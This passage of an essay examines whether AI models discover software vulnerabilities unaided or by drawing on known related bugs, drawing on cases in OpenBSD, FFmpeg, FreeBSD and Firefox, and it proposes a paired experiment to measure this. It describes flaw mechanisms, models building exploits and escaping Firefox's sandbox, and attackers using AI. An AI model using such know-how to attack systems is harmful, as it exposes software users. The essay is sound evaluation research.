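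Among the cases here, Mythos Preview's finds in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are the strongest evidence of open-ended discovery. The model's instruction amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", and each agent worked in a container with the program and its source code but no internet access. Anthropic says the model made nearly all its finds "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". People still chose the programs, and professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The successful OpenBSD run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search also produced several dozen other findings.

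FFmpeg is a widely used library for handling video. Its decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Each entry is a 16-bit number, and the largest possible value, 65,535, means "no slice". But nothing stopped an attacker from packing 65,536 slices into one frame, which gave the last slice that same number. The decoder then treated a neighbour that didn't exist as real and wrote outside its memory. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues judged it hard to exploit.

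Nobody pointed the model at an earlier bug, but the mistake was a familiar kind. FreeType's 2020 flaw and one of Mozilla's finds also involved forcing a large number into 16 bits. In Mozilla's case, a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a field in Firefox's layout code. A model can learn about this kind of mistake without seeing any particular seed bug.

Carlini and colleagues argue that finding a zero-day must be genuine because an unknown bug can't have been in the training data. That rules out recall of the bug itself, but the model could still have recalled the fix for the same mistake in related code.

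flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* makes this objection to another of Anthropic's prominent examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The flaw is much like the one in parser A. FreeBSD copied data from a network request into a space with 96 bytes left, but the only check allowed up to 400. According to the blog, FreeBSD's code and a version maintained at MIT both descend from code written at the University of Michigan. MIT fixed its version in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the code without the fix in 2008. The blog argues that Mythos Preview had seen the fix in training and merely retrieved it.

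If this history is right, the FreeBSD bug is a copied flaw that a clone detector might have caught. The fix could easily have been in the training data. That doesn't prove the model used it, because a competent reader could recognize such a plain overflow without remembering any fix. The fix also wouldn't explain the exploit, for which Mythos Preview worked out how to obtain the server's identifier and approximate start time, then split its attack across six requests. It is still reasonable to suspect that the model drew on the fix, because when Carlini and colleagues gave it known Linux bugs to exploit, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The FreeBSD bug is therefore weaker evidence of open-ended discovery than the OpenBSD bug, for which no one has identified a similar fix in the sources discussed here.

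Anthropic's regular test on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz is more informative because the company reports the number of attempts. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, or about one for every 12 entry points. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times and the second about 100 times. The entry point gives the model a place to start, and a crash isn't always a vulnerability. But all three models had the same help, so the test compares them fairly.

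Anthropic first had Opus 4.6 reproduce known vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. The model reproduced many, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had learned about some of them in training. The researchers then asked it to find new bugs in the current version. It reported one within twenty minutes, and the researchers had submitted 112 reports by the end of the project. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were real bugs, and Anthropic counts 22 vulnerabilities among them.

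Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview contributed 271 fixes to Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It based these ratings mostly on how the browser crashed, since it generally doesn't build exploits. Mozilla's own engineers reviewed and fixed the bugs, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the model's developer.

The prompt told the model that the code contained a bug, which is a clue comparable to a rumour. But a prompt that makes the same claim about every file gives no information about which files have bugs. Its main effect may be to keep the model searching, whereas o3 gave up in most of Heelan's runs on the login code. Mozilla's choice of files was a stronger clue because it drew on engineers' knowledge of the browser.

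Mozilla also noticed that the models often tried to use prototype pollution to escape Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do. In prototype pollution, an attacker alters a template that other JavaScript objects inherit from. Outside researchers had used it against Firefox before, and Mozilla had responded by locking the templates. The models may have drawn on those earlier attacks or only on the general technique. Either way, a search that starts with no seed can still rely heavily on earlier work. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

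OpenAI was testing whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit 20 recently disclosed V8 vulnerabilities when the model discovered and used two zero-days in the same engine. Because it had so many known V8 bugs available, this was closer to a seeded search than to open-ended discovery. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new bugs were related to the old ones.

In separate expert-led tests, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president told reporters it could do such work "without a person guiding each step". This description leaves open how much the experts contributed at the start. The results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in difficult targets, but weaker evidence about what it can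 do without any direction.

By April 2026, at least one model could find serious flaws in well-tested software without being given a known bug. The OpenBSD search and the OSS-Fuzz test are the best evidence for this, and Mozilla's fixes make it hard to dismiss the claim as exaggeration by the model's developer.

### Whether the 2024 result foretold these finds

The SQLite find came 18 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results. Google Project Zero did not predict such results from the find, and it considered open-ended research a poorer fit than variant analysis for the models of the time.

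The later finds also can't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro had this ability in 2024, because different models made them. Someone who raised their estimate for that model from 20% to 31% after the SQLite find has no reason to raise it again after Mythos Preview's success in OpenBSD.

General improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy could explain both results. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview's security skills came from such improvements and that Anthropic didn't explicitly train for them. If so, a forecaster who followed general coding ability might have made the same prediction without having heard of Big Sleep. Variant finding would come first because it is easier. Knowing that order isn't enough to predict how long the harder task will take, and in 2024 there was no earlier case from which to estimate the gap.

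There are now more cases, and the gaps between models have been short. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, where models mainly reproduce known bugs. Opus 4.6 found its 22 new Firefox vulnerabilities in February 2026. It produced only two working exploits for Firefox bugs, but when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. These cases all come from one company, and abilities that fail to appear don't get announced. Even so, the cases suggest that success with a seed is better evidence of what a model's successors may be able to do than of what the model itself can do.

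The 2024 work anticipated the method. Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview had much the same parts as Naptime, with a simpler prompt and no seed commit. Big Sleep showed on SQLite that this kind of setup could find a real bug, but how far it would go without a seed commit depended on models that didn't yet exist.

### Variant finding as a danger in itself

An attacker doesn't need open-ended discovery if old bugs lead to enough new ones. Variants made up a large share of the zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2022, before language models could help much. Suppose a model can't find a vulnerability without a known one to start from, but finds one variant for every 50 security fixes it reads. It would find about eight from Firefox's 423 fixes in April 2026. That rate is invented, but an attacker could also run the model on the fixes from every other open-source project.

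Exploitation matters as much as discovery. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into parts of an attack and combine them. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and built exploits for more than half of those. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A model that finds only variants but can exploit them could do more damage than one that finds entirely new bugs but can only produce crashes.

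Attackers already use AI on known bugs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check working demonstrations. The report doesn't establish that the group was looking for variants, but a small change to the prompts could adapt the same method to find them.

In May 2026 Google also described an attacker group that had used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day. Google was fairly confident that AI had played a meaningful part throughout, but CyberScoop reported that the company hadn't yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. The answer matters for judging the model's ability, though the victims would have been just as exposed if a person had found the flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more such cases, according to Axios' *AI-assisted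 hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

Open-ended discovery also makes variant finding more productive. When a model finds a new bug and developers fix it, others can use the fix to look for variants. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, but it published a small sample early because of interest in its work with Mythos Preview. Defenders have an advantage because maintainers know about a bug before they publish the fix. They can search their own code for variants first and release all the fixes together, although developers of similar programs can't start until they learn about the bug.

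## How a test could separate the two abilities

Big Sleep searched SQLite with a seed commit, and Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD without one. The two searches also differed in model, program and budget, so comparing their results can't show how much a seed helps. To find that out, testers would have to change only whether the model gets a seed.

### The same bug from three starting points

The testers first collect held-out bugs, which are real vulnerabilities that they know about and the model doesn't. For each one, they need an earlier, fixed bug in the same program with the same root cause. An agent then searches for the held-out bug under three conditions, with the same model, code, tools and budget each time. In the image viewer, where the held-out bug is the flaw in parser D, the conditions could be:

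| Condition | What the agent receives besides the current code | What it can learn from this |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant seed | The commit that added the length check to parser A | The place and the pattern |
| Unrelated commit | A commit that changed the colour of captions in parser A | The place |
| No seed | Nothing | Neither |

Both commits direct the agent to the caption code. If it finds the flaw in parser D more often with the relevant seed than with the unrelated commit, the pattern helped. If it does better with the unrelated commit than with no commit, the commit helped by showing the agent where to look. The success rate with no commit measures the model's unaided ability to find bugs like these.

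The unrelated commit is the hardest part to get right. It must be about as long as the relevant seed and about as close to the held-out bug in the code, or the comparison will mix up the effect of the bug pattern with the effect of location. It also must not reveal the missing rule. The June commit in the SQLite search would have been a poor choice, because its diff included code that handled negative column numbers correctly.

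Testers should also tell the agent the same thing under every condition about whether there is anything to find, because adding one sentence about a vulnerability to the instructions nearly tripled a model's score in the Naptime tests.

These three conditions show how much the pattern helps an agent that is already looking in the right area. To measure how much the pattern helps by itself, testers could add a fourth condition in which the agent receives a fix for a missing length check in an unrelated program, such as an audio player.

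The runs without a seed need two scores, one for finding the held-out bug and one for finding any other real vulnerability. An agent that overlooks parser D but finds the flaw in the printing code has succeeded at open-ended discovery. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) shows how much this can matter. Agents were given the code of programs with known bugs and asked to find, trigger and fix a vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of 920 tasks. In 65.9% of tasks, it also wrote a patch that stopped its own crash and passed the project's tests, but the patch also stopped the known bug in only 22.2% of tasks. Some patches may have been too shallow to fix the known bug completely, but most of the model's successes probably involved other bugs.

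Every held-out bug in this design has a known relative, so the results might not apply to bugs that resemble no earlier one. Testers could add a second set of bugs without known relatives and have the agent search for them both with an unrelated commit and without any commit.

### Keeping other clues out

Claude Opus 4.6 had no seed on Ghostscript until it found one in the project's history. Testers therefore have to remove the version history, changelogs, regression tests and comments that describe old bugs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, avoid most of this work by using compiled programs. Their test, DeepBinary, gives an agent a component of the Windows kernel, a tool for reading compiled code and a debugger, on virtual machines with no external network. The instructions name only the component and the Windows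 version.

Some hints always remain in the code. An agent can compare the five parsers and notice that only parser D lacks the check, but making that comparison is part of the skill being tested.

A model can also remember a seed from its training data. Both the held-out bug and the fix for the seed bug must therefore have become public after that data ended. A model that remembers the commit for parser A has a seed under every condition, even when the test doesn't provide one. Mythos Preview may have had such a seed when it found the FreeBSD bug. For DeepBinary, Kim and colleagues checked the dates of later Windows fixes and calculated that at most 27 of 248 findings (11%) could reflect an update the model had already seen.

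A comparison of older and newer bugs can miss the effect of memory. Shi and colleagues measured how often models found and fixed bugs disclosed before and after their training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older bugs and 18.8% of the newer ones, while GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% and 13.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but GPT-5.2's was large enough that a bigger sample might have confirmed it.

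In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a paired experiment. They took 20 vulnerabilities in which an application breaks its own rules, for example by letting an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. Six AI systems searched for each one both with the software's identity hidden and with it restored. They succeeded in 21.25% of attempts when it was hidden and 40.83% when it was restored. The same systems succeeded in only 14.58% of attempts on the full set of 132 vulnerabilities, so these 20 were easier than average, and the effect might be smaller or larger elsewhere.

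Some of that gain may come from general knowledge of the software rather than memory of a particular bug. Hiding the software's identity removes both sources, but it takes a lot of work. For the log-management program Graylog, Yang and colleagues changed its name, a web address and 13 other details. A program as familiar as SQLite would be harder to disguise.

Graders shouldn't know which condition produced a finding, so testers should first delete any mention of the seed from the agent's report. The graders then decide whether the agent found the held-out bug and how any other finding relates to the seed bug. DeepBinary uses a language model to recognize duplicates, which it defines as reports of bugs that one minimal fix would repair. Its grader correctly sorted 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, whereas comparing the function calls that led to each crash would have produced 20 groups.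 But this one-fix rule can't identify variants, because parsers A and D need separate fixes. Testers would have to choose a definition of "variant" before the experiment starts.

Testers also have to fix the budget in advance, because it can affect the score as much as a clue does. Claude Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 39.7% of the tasks set by Shi and colleagues with a limit of $10 per task, and in 66.3% without the limit. In DeepBinary, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 22 new bugs in its second million tokens of output and another 43 in its third, which a test that stopped after two million tokens would have missed.

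The published results should count every run, including those that ended in a false report or a refusal. Yang and colleagues recorded all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in one experiment as blocked. If they had counted these as ordinary failures, OpenAI's most capable model at the time would have seemed unable to find anything.

### An example with invented results

Suppose testers have 40 held-out bugs, and the agent searches for each one once under each condition. The results below are invented. The last column gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result:

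| Condition | Held-out bugs found | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant seed | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Unrelated commit | 15 of 40 | 38% | 24% to 53% |
| No seed | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |

The agent found nine more bugs with the relevant seed than with the unrelated commit, and nine more with the unrelated commit than with nothing. Each difference is 22.5 percentage points. Because the agent searched for the same 40 bugs every time, the uncertainty depends on how many bugs it found under only one of the two conditions being compared:

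95% range = (b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of bugs found only with the better clue, c is the number found only with the poorer one, and n is the number of held-out bugs. If b is 12 and c is 3 in both comparisons, each difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points.

The testers could conclude that the model finds some bugs of this kind unaided, and that the pattern and the place probably both help. They couldn't say which helps more. They would need about 160 bugs to halve the width of these ranges. Repeated runs on the same 40 would show how reliably the agent finds each one, but wouldn't make up for having so few bugs.

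Anyone who took the 24 finds with a relevant seed as a measure of unaided ability would overestimate it by a factor of four. With other results, the same 24 finds would mean something quite different:

| Relevant seed | Unrelated commit | No seed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | 6 | The seed helped mainly by showing where to look |
| 24 | 7 | 6 | The seed helped mainly by showing what to look for |
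| 24 | 23 | 22 | The model hardly needed the seed |
| 24 | 7 | 0 | The model depended heavily on the seed |

Even a result of 0 out of 40 would not prove that the model can't find such bugs alone, because it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Running the experiment on many models would let testers replace the invented success rates in the earlier probability example with measured ones.

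The computing cost would be modest. DeepBinary's 204 searches cost $53,500, or about $260 each. At that rate, the 120 searches in this example would cost about $31,000. Finding enough suitable bugs would be harder. The Chromium survey found only 32 variants in a year of rewarded reports, and testers would have to exclude any that became public before a model's training cutoff.

### How existing tests compare

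The AI Cyber Challenge included searches both with and without a code change. For its final in August 2025, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, the organizers put 63 vulnerabilities, most of them artificial, into open-source programs. The teams' systems received a code change and looked for bugs it had introduced in 32 challenges, and searched a whole codebase in 16 others.

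Neither this contest nor the other tests in the table combine all three conditions:

| Test | What the agent receives | Closest condition | What a paired experiment would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, code changes | The change that introduced the target bug | Unrelated commit, but with a more exact location | A search for a related bug elsewhere |
| AI Cyber Challenge, whole codebases | The code | No seed | The same bugs with a seed |
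| *CyberGym*, main task | The code and a description of the target bug | None, because the clue describes the target itself | A seed bug that differs from the target |
| *CyberGym*, no description | The code | No seed | The same bugs with a seed |
| End-to-end task by Shi and colleagues | The code and tools to build it | No seed | The same bugs with a seed |
| DeepBinary by Kim and colleagues | A compiled program | No seed | The same bugs with a seed |
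| BugStone's prompt comparison | One function, with or without a seed patch | Relevant seed, compared with the place alone | A search for the right function |

BugStone's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing the bug pattern. The model always received the right function, so the seed patch could help only by showing what was wrong. InfraScope's comparison is less useful here because every tool had some information from the seed bugs.

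In the AI Cyber Challenge, the code changes that contained planted bugs were at most 1,407 lines long. A change of that size narrows a search of Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, by a factor of more than 3,000. But *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on Team Atlanta's system, reports that bugs in the older code earned no points in these challenges. So a system that learned a pattern from the change and found an older variant elsewhere would have earned no points for it.

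According to IBM, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted bugs. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs, and it could trigger 34. The teams found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, and 15 of those 22 were in code-change challenges. Since the organizers had put 30 bugs in code changes and 33 in whole codebases, this suggests that a change is a useful clue when fuzzing fails.

The contest can't show how useful this is, because the two kinds of challenge contained different bugs, often in different programs. For example, all six curl bugs were in code changes, while all five bugs in the proxy program shadowsocks were in a whole-codebase challenge. The time limits also differed. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a system for repairing vulnerabilities, lists 6 hours for a code change and 12 for a whole codebase.

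The shadowsocks challenge also happened to test variant analysis. Its five bugs were buffer overflows that followed the same pattern at different points in one long function. Three teams' systems patched some of these bugs without triggering them, and Zhang and colleagues explain that some systems recognized the pattern and fixed every instance together. These systems used the pattern successfully, but they didn't have to search beyond one function.

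*CyberGym* tests agents at four levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the code. The higher levels add, in turn, a description of the target bug, a record of the function calls that led to the crash, and the patch. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the bugs with only the code and 9.4% with a description. Among the 142 bugs disclosed after its training cutoff, it reproduced five with only the code and eight with a description. That difference of three bugs could easily be due to chance, even if the eight included all five.

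The score without a description also misses part of open-ended discovery, because an agent gets credit only for the target bug. The researchers counted new vulnerabilities separately. While trying to reproduce known bugs, agents produced 759 crashes on versions where developers had already fixed the target bug. These crashes revealed nine of the 34 zero-days and the 18 incomplete fixes. The other 25 zero-days came from searches of 431 projects with no description. These totals don't show which starting point works better, because the researchers used different models and numbers of runs for each. They also don't show whether any of the nine were variants, which would require comparing each one with the bug the agent was trying to reproduce.

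*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports similar crashes from an agent called PAGENT. Judging by its logs, the agent found most of them by running the program and observing what happened. Once an input reached the code around the known bug, it could trigger another flaw there. The agent would then find the second flaw because of its location, without needing to know what the two flaws had in common.

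Shi and colleagues write that agents in the end-to-end task receive no information about the known bug. But in their analysis of 200 runs, they describe successful agents as starting by "parsing the vulnerability description", and they don't explain the inconsistency. If some agents did have a description, those runs were searches with a seed.

DeepBinary is a clearer test of open-ended discovery. Across all experiments, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had searched. Inspecting the right code isn't enough to find a flaw. In 77 of 110 cases in which a model found such a flaw, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a new bug there.

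DeepBinary could also be turned into a paired experiment with little extra work. Kim and colleagues have collected 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft later fixed in 11 of the 12 target programs, with a date and root-cause description for each. They use this collection to check what models might have seen in training. Testers could instead give agents either one of these fixes as a seed or an unrelated change to the same component, then have them search a version of Windows that includes the fix.

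### What developers would need to disclose

Developers often publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested a new model. *CyberGym* has appeared in system cards for the Claude, Kimi and GLM models, although a score on its main task isn't direct evidence of discovery. Kim and colleagues report that Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because its models had become too capable for it. They also say that several AI developers have adopted DeepBinary, and cite OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 as an example. This change would bring published scores closer to measuring open-ended discovery, but a score from a test without a seed doesn't show how much more the same model could find with one.

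When a developer announces that a model found new vulnerabilities, readers need five facts to judge what kind of search it was:

- the exact instructions
- any bug, commit or advisory that the model received, and whether it could read the project's history
- who chose the program and the files to examine
- the number of runs, their budget and the number of false reports
- how each new bug relates to bugs that developers had already fixed

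Google supplied much of this for the SQLite search, but not the number of runs or false reports. OpenAI left out the last item for the two V8 bugs that GPT-6 Astra found. A developer that keeps full records of its runs could report most of these facts without running another experiment.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify what the model starts from, so it could be tested in two ways. Testers who want to estimate the danger from attackers should let the model use everything an attacker could collect, including public commits and advisories, while those who want to measure open-ended discovery have to remove all of it. In the invented example, the 24 bugs found with a relevant seed are the better guide to what an attacker could do, and the 6 found without one to the model's unaided ability. An assessor with only the lower figure would underestimate the danger, so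 a threshold based on zero-days should require both tests.
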